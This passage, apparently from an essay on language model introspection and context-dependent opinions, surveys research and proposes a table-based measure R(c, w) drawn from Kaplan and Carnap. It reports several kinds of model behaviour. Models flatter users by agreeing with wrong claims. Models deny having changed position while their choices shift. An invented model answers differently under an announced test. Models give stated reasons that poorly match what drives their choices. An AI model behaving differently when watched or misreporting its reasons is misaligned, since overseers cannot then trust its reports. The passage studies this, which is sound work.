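In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a task with a short, exact answer to separate having information from reporting it. A model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers altered its activations at one of them, then had to give that sentence's number. The researchers also tested whether a probe could identify the number from the model's activations just before it answered.

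Researchers tracked the open model OLMo 3 32B through its training. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance level. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Early on, the model had the numbers 1 to 9 in its vocabulary and the answer in its activations, but had not learned to connect them.

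The gap also depended on where the researchers intervened. When they altered a later layer instead of the first, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so one poor result does not prove that a model lacks access in general.

A successful probe also does not prove that a model has beliefs. Rubin and colleagues repeated the test, without the question, on untrained networks with random weights. A probe applied just after the list still identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% when nothing had been altered. A random network has no beliefs, so the trace was an effect of the disturbance passing through the layers. They also cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models accurately reported an internal signal by relying on something else that was correlated with it.

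Zou and colleagues found that different components affect whether a model reports a change and where it reports the change to be. Their models had to name which of ten positions had an injected concept, or answer "none". The three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged across several ways of labelling the positions, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. A small group of attention heads, the units that move information between words, affected whether the model named any position. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named.

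When the researchers reset only the first group to its state without an injection, the models more often answered "none", even if the later heads were still supplying the location. In those cases, a model has the information and a word for it but still reports that nothing happened. A similar cause may explain the latent detection that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found, where the middle layers showed a strong "yes" but the model answered "no", though neither study tested this.

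### What a new word could repair

All these experiments let the models answer with a number, a "yes" or an ordinary name, so a lack of words is unlikely to explain the failures. They show that models often can't access what they are asked to report, even when they have the words for it. But the experiments could not have found a belief for which no word exists, so we don't know how often models can access a belief but lack the words to report it.

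A new word such as "glim" can help only if the state it names already affects what the model reports. We can test this by having the model answer without the word. Suppose it can sort unfamiliar stories into those it would mark down for their quotations and those it wouldn't, and its actual choices match. Then a word such as "brindled" would let it name a distinction it can already make.

If no single forward pass represents a habit, training the model to use a new word for it would amount to teaching the model a fact about itself from outside. Blandfort and Pawar's results with fine-tuned models suggest that this can work within narrow limits, and that the fact may go out of date as the training changes the habit. If the model is instead withholding what it could report, it needs a different remedy, such as changing the training that taught it to deny having thoughts, or asking it what AI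 agents in general would do.

Some questions about belief can be answered with little access to one's own internal states. Singh and colleagues mention a view, developed by the philosopher Alex Byrne, that people can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. The assistant can answer whether it believes the Herald is reliable by thinking about the Herald, without examining itself. But it cannot learn this way why it chose the Courier this morning, or how often it does so. If it reads in the operator's log that it picked the Courier 87 times out of 100, it can report that figure correctly, but so could anyone else who had read the log.

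## The case that a model's opinion belongs to a context

The operator's log covers only one job, choosing stories for the front page of a news site. Suppose a student asks the same assistant for help with an essay about the press, and it recommends the Herald as a careful source. On one view, the question of whether the log or the recommendation shows what the assistant really thinks of the Herald has no answer, just as nobody can say how long a drive takes without knowing where it starts. On this view, the assistant has a separate opinion of the Herald for each context, and a self-report gives the one it has in the context where it is asked.

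On this view, the assistant's answers can still be consistent within each context. It might favour the Courier on the front page every day and the Herald in essays every day. But it has no further opinion underlying both answers that a better question or a larger vocabulary could bring out.

### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues argued that models have stable values. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices fitted a consistent scale, which held when the questions were reworded or translated into seven languages. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these checks change the question's wording but not the model's task. They gave five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices as part of different tasks: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video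 script. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The experiments produced over 1.2 million decisions.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two had factual answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons (40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual traits). The order of the options cannot explain this, because the models saw each pair of countries in both orders and the test used only the choices that were the same in both.

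For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, but paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did so in 8 of 150, or about the 5% that chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including a death prevented in one of seven world regions, a gift of a million dollars, 100 elephants saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The researchers used each model's choices in each context to calculate a score for every outcome. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification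 above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how far the exchange rate between two outcomes, A and B, varied across the five contexts:

R = (largest |μ_A / μ_B|) / (smallest |μ_A / μ_B|).

R was 2.47 for the median pair. That figure probably overstates the effect of context, because R cannot fall below 1 and any noise in the scores pushes it up. The changes in rank are better evidence, since the researchers tested them against chance.

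The results fit well with the view that a model's opinions depend partly on context. Context made little difference to how the model ranked world events such as nuclear war, but it made more difference to how the model ranked animals, human lives and its own survival, where facts give less guidance. A correlation of 0.96 does not fit the stronger view that nothing carries over from one context to another.

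Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral question was a distinctive context too, so it doesn't reveal a model's own opinion any more than other contexts do. When asked the neutral question, the models reasoned in a formal style and hedged more than in any other context, and all five favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than they did on average.

### Debates, books and a paragraph about tables

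Context also builds up during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its position, gave it something to do, and then asked again. In some trials it debated a moral dilemma or a safety question with another model, or the other model tried to persuade it. In others it read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a topic online, and the questions were about policies such as a ban on single-use plastics.

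The researchers measured behaviour separately by giving the model a task in which each action implied a position. For example, a model that supports the ban on plastics might have to choose cutlery for an event.

| Model and activity | Change in stated position | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
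| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The 54.7% figure comes from ten rounds of discussion. Merely asking again probably explains little of it, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after doing research, although that test used different questions. After in-depth reading, the models' stated political positions tended to move towards the politics of the text.

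Statements and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After a debate, GPT-5 changed what it said more than what it did, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. In persuasion trials, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, whereas behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng adds in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that a model can deny that its position has changed while making different choices. A self-report from late in a long conversation can therefore be wrong about how the model now acts, even if an earlier one was right.

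A model that changes its mind after reading a good argument is behaving sensibly, so the researchers checked whether relevant information caused the shifts. On a smaller set of questions, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's positions. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, the figure was still 90%. They conclude that the general framing of the texts matters more than specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed 90% of its positions after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, so those seem to have been enough, even if they weren't necessary.

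Text unrelated to politics can also shift a model's political answers. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to rarely refuse to answer, a paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right. Paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates each moved it by about one point, and a paragraph about Donald Trump moved it by 5.25.

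A table has no obvious connection to taxation, and all six household objects moved the score in the same direction, so the presence of an extra paragraph may have mattered more than its subject. The model also sometimes took on a role suggested by the paragraph, imitating Trump or, in one answer, beginning "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)". Household objects had little effect on the Mistral models, and the study tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may be steadier.

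In *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave twelve models 19 economic statements from the same test, then presented supporting and opposing arguments to see whether the models' opinions changed. The left-leaning models kept their position in about 48% of cases and the right-leaning ones in about 58%. The researchers call an opinion "true" if the model keeps it and "pretending" if it doesn't. "Pretending" is too harsh, because someone can sincerely hold a view and give it up on hearing a good argument.

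Kabir and colleagues also told the models to answer as a left-wing person and as a right-wing person. They counted a model as consistent on a topic if it firmly held one side in at least one of the three settings and never firmly held the other. By this measure, the models were consistent on 58% to 95% of topics. Assigned roles therefore seldom led a model to hold firm, opposite opinions on the same topic. More often, a model was firm in one setting and easily moved in another.

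### One opinion for several audiences

A doctor might tell a colleague that a treatment usually fails and tell a frightened patient that it is worth trying. She has one opinion of the treatment and adapts what she says to her listener. A model may do the same, in which case the experiments so far show only that it expresses one opinion in many ways.

A model that picks a country while writing a video script may be choosing what the user would say, as a ghostwriter does for a client. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Geng and colleagues note that a model's internal belief may differ from both what it says and what it does.

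The two readings lead to different predictions about the model's internal states. If the assistant has one opinion of the Herald, the same internal state should represent it when the assistant fills a front page and when it helps a student with an essay. Changing that state should change what the assistant says or does in both tasks. If it has a separate opinion for each context, researchers should be able to change the state behind its front-page choices without changing its advice to the student. That result alone would not show that the opinions are separate, because the researchers might have changed only how a single opinion is expressed on the front page. They would also have to search for a shared state and fail to find one.

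A simpler test needs no access to activations. If a model gives an answer to please an audience, the answer should change when that audience cannot see it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran this test on GPT-5.6 and Claude models. They chose factual questions that the models answered correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong answer was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The claim pulled the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions.

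Shapira and colleagues conclude that models mostly treat the claim as information and give it too much weight. Their other results support this, since a claim from a seemingly credible source moved the models more than the user's own opinion did. When the two conflicted, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. So a model that resists users may simply resist correction in general.

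Two things weaken the case against the audience reading. First, training may have left models with a habit of agreeing that operates whether or not anyone is watching. Second, if models weigh a user's claim as evidence, they should weigh it more when the user is an expert, but *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' stated expertise hardly affected how often models agreed with their mistakes, which averaged 63.7%. Both studies also used questions with correct answers. A model might adapt to its audience much more on a question such as whether the Herald is any good, where no grader could mark it wrong.

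The order of events inside a model is another clue that its opinion belongs to a context. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's stated opinion reached the last position of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased the retrieval. At that stage the model had no finished answer to disguise, unlike the doctor, who forms a judgement before softening it.

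Someone who thinks a model has a single opinion could reply that its weights still store the right answer when it gives a wrong one, as a nervous student still knows a date that she gets wrong in an exam. That is plausible for facts, because the models answer correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer. It is harder to apply to the 15 countries. If a model ranks their vibes one way for Reddit and another way for the news, we have no more reason to think it stores one ranking than the other.

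Some evidence does favour the view that a model holds one opinion across contexts, even on contested questions. When Gurnee and colleagues made Claude endorse an option it had not preferred, they found an unspoken "BUT", which suggests that something of its original preference survived in a context where its words gave no sign of it.

### Beliefs that form as the model reads

If a model's beliefs are in its activations, it has no belief about the Herald until it reads something that produces one. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses roughly this definition, treating beliefs as representations that emerge in response to an input and can compete with each other. A model that reads "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York" may form representations of both New York and Paris.

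To measure the competition, the researchers copied each activation they tested from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted that activation as carrying Paris. The dominance of Paris is the share of tested activations that carry it, and the difference between two answers' shares shows which is ahead.

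With no suggestion in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B's stored answer led the rival answer by a median of 0.45. A neutral mention of the rival reduced that lead to 0.34. When the prompt asserted the rival as fact, the rival led by 0.35. Its lead was 0.40 if the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia and 0.22 if it attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post. Llama 3.3 70B moved in the same directions, but its stored answer stayed ahead in every case. Strengthening the losing answer's representation shifted the models towards that answer in 67% to 85% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

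So the context changes more than the final choice of words. But the definition ties a belief to an input, so it cannot settle whether a more lasting opinion lies behind the representations. The measure also shows which answer takes up more of the computation, which may not be the answer the model represents as true. Researchers have to look for a word in the output, so they can detect only beliefs that have words, a limit the paper acknowledges.

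In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for a representation of truth. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When the model was told that it was "opposite day", the probe began to score false answers as true, so it had partly learned which answer the situation called for. The researchers then trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included.

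They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. At the start, the probe scored "no" as the true answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but by the end it scored "yes" as true. Its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A script Gemma had not written caused the same reversal, while a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

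If the model had kept one belief and changed only how it expressed it, a good probe for truth should have given the same reading throughout. But Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation may cue the model to play a role, and the probe may then detect what is true for the character. If a chat assistant is itself a character, as Shanahan holds, its belief may consist only of what is true for that character. Whether the belief changed remains an open question if it belongs to the underlying model instead.

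It may also be unclear which internal signal would count as the single belief. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four signs of confidence while a user responded to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to factual questions. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy rose. The probability it assigned to its own wording often rose. A probe trained to detect correct answers gave higher scores both to errors the model repeated and to errors it had corrected. The probability the model assigned to its answer being true barely moved, except when the user proposed a plausible wrong answer. Tran rightly argues that these signals cannot all measure one underlying confidence, but one of them still might. The probe result also failed to hold up on new questions for most of the other models.

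The evidence supports different conclusions for different subjects. A model probably has one stored answer about the capital of France, which some contexts prevent it from giving. On matters of taste and contested value, there is much less sign that a single opinion underlies its varied answers. Whether a newspaper like the Herald deserves trust is an intermediate case, because it depends on both the paper's factual errors and a judgment about how much they should count.

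### Answers that belong to another context

Suppose a researcher sees the assistant pass over the Herald for weeks while filling the front page. She opens a new chat and asks what it thinks of the paper, and it replies that the Herald is reliable. This doesn't show that the assistant has a distrust it cannot put into words, because she has compared a choice made in one context with an answer given in another. The assistant may distrust the Herald only while filling the front page, and may be able to say so if asked then.

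A change of context may explain some of the mismatches between statements and choices, including those that Schuster and colleagues found, because their direct question and their choice test gave the models different information. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study still predicted their own behaviour poorly when they saw the exact test items.

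If the assistant says "The Herald is reliable" in the new chat, that can be an accurate report of the opinion it has there. But "I never favour one paper over another" also covers the front page, and the log could show that it is false. A model can sincerely state an opinion in one context and be badly wrong about the opinions it has in others.

The researcher could instead ask during the front-page task, just after the assistant has rejected one of the Herald's stories. Her question would still change the context slightly, and could give the assistant a reason that played no part in its choice. But if the assistant now says that it distrusts the Herald, its earlier reply did not show that it lacked the words. If it keeps rejecting the Herald's stories and still cannot say why, the change of context no longer explains this failure. She can then return to asking whether it lacks a word for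 the way the Herald arranges quotations or has no access to its reason.

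## Testing opinions across contexts and possible worlds

If the assistant trusts the Herald in an essay but not on the front page, a researcher can keep both answers by recording the context of each. She should also record what she asked the assistant to assume. It could answer yes to "Would you trust the Herald if it corrected its mistakes the same day?" and no to "Would you trust it if it never corrected them?" without changing its mind, because the questions are about different situations.

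Decades ago, philosophers of language distinguished variation across contexts from variation across possible worlds to explain words such as "I" and "now". Their distinction lets a researcher describe an opinion by the situations in which the model answers yes, so the model doesn't need a word for it.

### Context and world

In *Index, context, and content*, Lewis (1997) defines a context as a time, place and possible world where someone says a sentence. An index is a list of such features, which need not fit together. For example, it can combine a speaker with a time before his birth and a world in which he never lived.

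Lewis argued that a theory of meaning needs both contexts and indices. The truth of a sentence can depend on countless features of the situation, and an index, which is a list of such features, is likely to leave some out. Indices are still needed because their features can be changed one at a time, whereas moving a speaker to another century changes nearly everything else about the context.

The same contrast applies to experiments on models. Instructing the assistant to act as an agent with access to files may also change its guesses about who is reading, what they want and whether it is being tested. A question about a hypothetical situation can change just one fact.

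In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1989) uses the sentence "I do not exist" to show why a theory must distinguish contexts from possible worlds. Anyone who says it says something false, but what she says would have been true if she had never been born. A listener can see this by using the actual context to identify who "I" is, then considering a world without that person. It would be a mistake to look for a speaker in that other world, since it may not contain one.

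Kaplan therefore gives a sentence two kinds of meaning. When John and Mary both say "I am hungry", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they follow the same rule, on which "I" refers to whoever is speaking. But John says that John is hungry, and Mary says that Mary is. Kaplan calls the rule the sentence's character, and what each of them says its content. In simplified form, both are functions:

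character: context → content

content: possible world → true or false.

In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan adds that content is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had called an intension.

The sentence "I am here now" shows why a single list of features cannot represent both the context in which a sentence is spoken and the possible world in which it is evaluated. Nobody can say it falsely, yet it isn't a necessary truth, since the speaker could have been somewhere else. Early theories, including one that Kaplan had held, used a single list. If the list could pair a speaker with a place where she was not, the theory wrongly allowed "I am here now" to be false when spoken. If it could not, the theory wrongly made "Necessarily, I am here now" true. Treating the context and the possible world as separate inputs avoids both errors.

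Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, write Kaplan's theory in a form that lets a computer check proofs. In their notation, the meaning of a sentence has the type

c ⇒ w ⇒ bool,

which means that it takes a context, then a world, and returns true or false.

### The definition of R(c, w)

A model's answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next, so a record of its opinion needs a rate instead of a single "true" or "false". For a fixed question,

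R(c, w) is the fraction of trials in context c about world w in which the model says yes.

An indexed opinion is an answer recorded with its context and its world. These opinions form a table with a row for each context and a column for each world. Each row resembles what Kaplan calls a content, because it maps worlds to answers, and the whole table resembles what he calls a character.

The table only partly resembles Kaplan's theory. In his theory, the conventions of the language fix a sentence's character, and a change of context changes the proposition the sentence expresses. In the table, a change of context may instead change the model's opinion about the same thing. A researcher studying changes of opinion should therefore avoid words whose reference depends on the context.

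Models also interpret some of those words badly. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 1,600 questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". A short description before each sentence suggested either the right interpretation or a wrong one. Outside quotation marks, the models interpreted "I" correctly 99% of the time. With "here", they relied almost entirely on the description, so their accuracy was above 96% or below 2%, depending on which interpretation it suggested. Inside quotation marks, "tomorrow" should mean the day after the quoted person spoke, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro never interpreted it that way. Newer models may do better. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the person, place or date, as in "the assistant", "the Lisbon office" and "3 May".

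### Supposing and telling

A researcher who wants to know whether a backup matters can tell the assistant that a file has one, which changes the context c, or ask what would be right if it had one, which changes the possible world w. The two are easy to confuse because their prompts use nearly the same words.

An assistant that reads "This file has a backup" may doubt the statement, suspect a test, or conclude that the file is valuable. Any of these could change its answer. If the researcher instead asks it to suppose there is a backup, it can answer without believing there is one.

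Supposing also covers situations that the researcher can't create by telling the assistant something. For example, she can ask whether the Herald would be reliable if nobody had ever built a language model. The assistant could never be in that situation because it is a language model, just as nobody can truly say "I do not exist".

A researcher who does not specify the possible world may misread a model's refusal. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of remarks such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is". Its twelve test cases vary the state of the world, the speaker's evidence and the speaker's beliefs. A model shown only the remark might reject it just because it thinks a suitable case is unlikely, so the researchers also described the case and asked whether the remark made sense there. Similarly, an assistant might object to deleting a file because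 it assumes that most deletions are permanent, even if it would approve of deleting a recoverable file.

The researcher can check whether the assistant distinguishes what it is told from what it is asked to suppose by making the two conflict. She tells it that the file has no backup, then asks what would be right if it had one. The assistant should answer as if the backup exists. If it answers as if there is no backup, it is not judging the world she asked about, and she can't use its answers to fill in the table.

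### Carnap's questions about possible cases

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) had already described a way to find out what someone means by asking about possible cases. He imagines a linguist studying the German of a man called Karl. The linguist can point at animals and ask whether Karl would call them "Pferd". But since there are no unicorns to point at, every answer Karl can give fits both "horse" and "horse or unicorn" as dictionary entries. Carnap took the philosopher W. V. Quine to hold that there is then no fact about which entry is right.

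Carnap replied that the linguist can describe an animal like a horse but with one horn, or show Karl a picture, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If Karl says no, that supports translating the word as "horse". By asking about enough cases, the linguist can work out the word's intension, roughly the condition something must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word. The cases may break the laws of nature, as long as the linguist can describe them without contradiction.

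Carnap's linguist can ask Karl to suppose that there are unicorns, even if Karl doesn't believe in them, because people discuss plans, dreams and fairy tales without difficulty. If Karl refused to discuss things that don't exist, the linguist could lie and claim to have seen unicorns, but Carnap thought this "by no means necessary".

Strange cases also show where a word's meaning is unsettled. Karl can easily tell which living animals are human, but he would hesitate over a creature halfway between a man and a dog, because he has never had to classify one. Carnap calls this intensional vagueness and concludes that Karl does not completely understand his own word. An assistant's opinions may have similar gaps. The assistant could have a firm view of ordinary newspapers but none of a paper that is always accurate but copies every story from a rival. A test that allowed only "yes" and "no" would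 hide these gaps, so the assistant should also be free to say that it cannot decide.

Carnap then replaced Karl with a robot. The robot can see an object or read a description of one, and a separate input gives it a word. It says whether the word applies, or abstains if it has too little information. Investigators could question the robot as they did Karl, or calculate its answers from its blueprint, just as engineers can measure a car's acceleration by driving it or work it out from the engine. Carnap thought the blueprint more powerful because it could reveal the whole condition for applying a word at once. An open language model's weights are something like a blueprint, and researchers can inspect all of them. But they can't yet work out the conditions for the model's opinions from these billions of numbers, so they mostly still have to question it.

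In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen replaces Carnap's robot with a language model. The model receives a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, then outputs a judgment on whether the concept applies. Allen wants to help people who design or revise concepts compare what a definition covers with the facts in a database such as Wikidata. Allen says the method depends on trusting the model to capture the concept's meaning.

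Carnap's robot receives a word but no definition, and the investigator works out from its answers when it applies the word. Carnap's version is the better guide for studying opinions, because the researcher wants to discover when the assistant trusts a newspaper. She also doesn't have to assume that the assistant uses "reliable" as she does, since its answers about particular cases can show whether it does.

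### Content without a word of its own

Each yes or no answer narrows down what the assistant's opinion could be. Ten worlds allow 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of answers, and the assistant doesn't need a word for any of them. Suppose it distrusts stories that quote critics late, unless the story is short or the reporter is well known. English has no word for that condition, and the assistant might be unable to state it. But its answers about ten well-chosen stories could distinguish this opinion from a concern about fact-checking.

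The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of facts that vary. If k facts can each be true or false, there are 2^k combinations and 2^(2^k) possible patterns of answers. Two facts allow 16 patterns, three allow 256 and four allow 65,536, and few of these have names.

Kirkpatrick, in *Contextualism preserved*, argues against the view that a belief is a sentence stored in the mind. On that view, a pattern of assent without a sentence could not be a belief. Suppose a woman in Oxford notices rain and stores the sentence "It is raining here". When she reaches Cambridge, the stored sentence is about Cambridge. She could have stored "It is raining in Oxford" instead, but only if she knew where she was. Kirkpatrick prefers an account based on the work of Lewis, Kaplan and Robert Stalnaker, on which belief is not essentially linguistic. That leaves room for a belief whose content is a set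 of possible worlds, even if no sentence corresponds to it.

Still, ten answers determine the pattern only for those ten worlds. Many conditions give the same results in all ten but differ in an eleventh, just as "horse" and "horse or unicorn" apply to the same animals among those Karl can see.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, prove that in some cases no finite number of questions is enough for a system to learn the meaning of expressions in a programming language from text alone. Programmers often write assertions, lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. In the proof, the system can ask for this check on any two expressions in any context.

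The system can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the given expression. It then uses that string's position number to represent the expression's meaning, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

The method can fail if values depend on context. The counterexample uses programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the system tries various values of n up to 1,000, and the check succeeds every time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. Even if the check keeps succeeding for larger values of n, M could still be a finite number larger than any the system has tried.

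A similar problem can arise with opinions. Suppose the assistant approves of deleting a file if fewer than M people use it. If it approves for every number up to 1,000, the researcher can't tell whether it would object at 1,001 or never. But the proof requires the system to be right in every context, which may be more than she needs. If she knows that M lies between 1 and 1,024, and the assistant answers consistently, she can find M with ten questions, because each one can halve the range. Merrill and colleagues make the same point about their programs when n has a maximum, but they make no strong claims about natural language.

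### Running the test

To fill in a table of R(c, w), the researcher chooses a question and lists the facts that might affect the answer, plus one she expects to be irrelevant. She combines the facts into worlds and describes each in a few plain sentences. Then she chooses the contexts, such as a plain question, a role as an agent and an announced test, and asks the question about every world in every context.

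A researcher should run each trial in a fresh conversation, because earlier answers would otherwise become part of the context, and should vary the wording and the order of the options. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) is an example of careful practice. For each scenario, it reports the number of answers per cell and how the researchers balanced the order of the options. Another language model sorted the answers into fixed categories, and a researcher who checked a sample agreed with its labels 97% of the time. Most disagreements were about answers that hedged between options, so hedged answers need their own category.

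Finally, the researcher should test her description of the assistant's opinion by predicting the assistant's answers to cases she has not used. A description that fits only the original worlds might just summarize them.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, show how to make such predictions. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on everything, so every choice involved a trade-off. For each model and subject, they used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much each attribute mattered:

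log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, each d is A's advantage on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices.

They then used the weights to predict the models' choices on 100 new problems, and the predictions were correct 80.4% of the time. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, and their answers matched the one the weights indicated only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software problems to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy problems. When one attribute was clearly irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it.

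The attribute weights do not identify the true reason for each choice. They sometimes predict the wrong option, and when two attributes matter almost equally, a model that names the slightly less important one as the most important is hardly mistaken. Still, the choices followed a pattern that the models could only partly report, even though every attribute had an ordinary name.

No published test appears to have exactly this form. Freedman and Toni's main experiment varies the subject of the decision, but not the role in which the model answers. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) comes closer to varying worlds and contexts together. In one example, models read about someone who had baked a cake and chose what a speaker should say about it. The researchers varied the speaker's real opinion from one star to five. They also had models judge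 the scene from outside, take the speaker's place or assist the speaker, and they instructed some models to be informative, kind or both. But the study measured how models balance honesty and kindness, not which statements they agree with.

Other studies use other parts of the method. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) systematically varies the facts in stories about accidents and other harms, with 472 versions in each language. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses questions with an "if" clause to test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict another. The measure R(c, w) combines such parts with Kaplan's distinction and Carnap's method. It is not an established measure, and its practical value is still unknown.

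### An invented example

In a fictional example, a researcher asks a model, "May the assistant delete the file?" She tests the question in four possible worlds, where the deletion is either reversible or irreversible and the owner either has or hasn't been told about it. She runs 20 trials for each combination of context and world and counts the yes answers.

| Context | Reversible, owner told | Reversible, owner not told | Irreversible, owner told | Irreversible, owner not told |
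|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 19 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent role | 18 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Announced test | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For the plain question, R is 19/20 = 0.95 in the first world and 4/20 = 0.20 in the last. To measure the effect of reversibility, she compares the two reversible worlds with the two irreversible ones:

(19 + 17)/40 − (6 + 4)/40 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points.

The effect of the owner's knowledge is

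(19 + 6)/40 − (17 + 4)/40 = 0.10, or 10 points.

| Context | Effect of reversibility | Effect of the owner's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 65 points | 10 points |
| Agent role | 60 points | 15 points |
| Announced test | 10 points | 5 points |

The model's stated reason, when the researcher asks for it, is the owner's consent. The first two rows suggest otherwise, because reversibility has a much larger effect. The small effects could be due to chance. With 20 trials per cell, each figure in the second table has a margin of error of about 16 to 18 points, so the owner's knowledge may make no difference. The researcher would need about 210 trials per cell to reduce the margin to 5 points for the plain question.

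She should not yet conclude that the model is wrong about its reason. An owner may know about a deletion without agreeing to it, and none of her worlds specified whether the owner had agreed. She could add worlds in which the owner agrees or refuses. If the model's answers differed a great deal between them, consent would matter after all, though reversibility would still be an important reason that the model left out.

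*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses a similar check on real models. A model explains why it rejected a candidate by naming a fact missing from the profile, and the researchers then add that fact. In three small open models, adding the fact affected the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but only by about 0.02. So a stated reason can have some influence on a decision without explaining much of it.

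In the invented example, the model's answers to the plain question predict its answers in the agent role well, differing by only one answer in each world. They poorly predict its answers in the announced test, where it says yes in 18 of 80 trials instead of 46 and reversibility has little effect. The average effect of reversibility across the three contexts is 45 points, which does not match the effect in any of them.

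The model might be more cautious in the announced test, or might be giving the answers it expects an evaluator to want. The results in the table fit either explanation, but they show that someone who relied only on the announced test would badly misjudge what the model says in the agent role.

The researcher could test this account further with a new world, such as one where the file can be recovered, but only after a week. If the model's opinion depends on how easily someone can undo the deletion, R should fall between the values for the reversible and irreversible worlds. If R stays near 0.9, the opinion probably depends only on whether recovery is possible. If R falls to about 0.2, the delay may affect the opinion as much as permanent loss does.

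### A pattern that nobody can name

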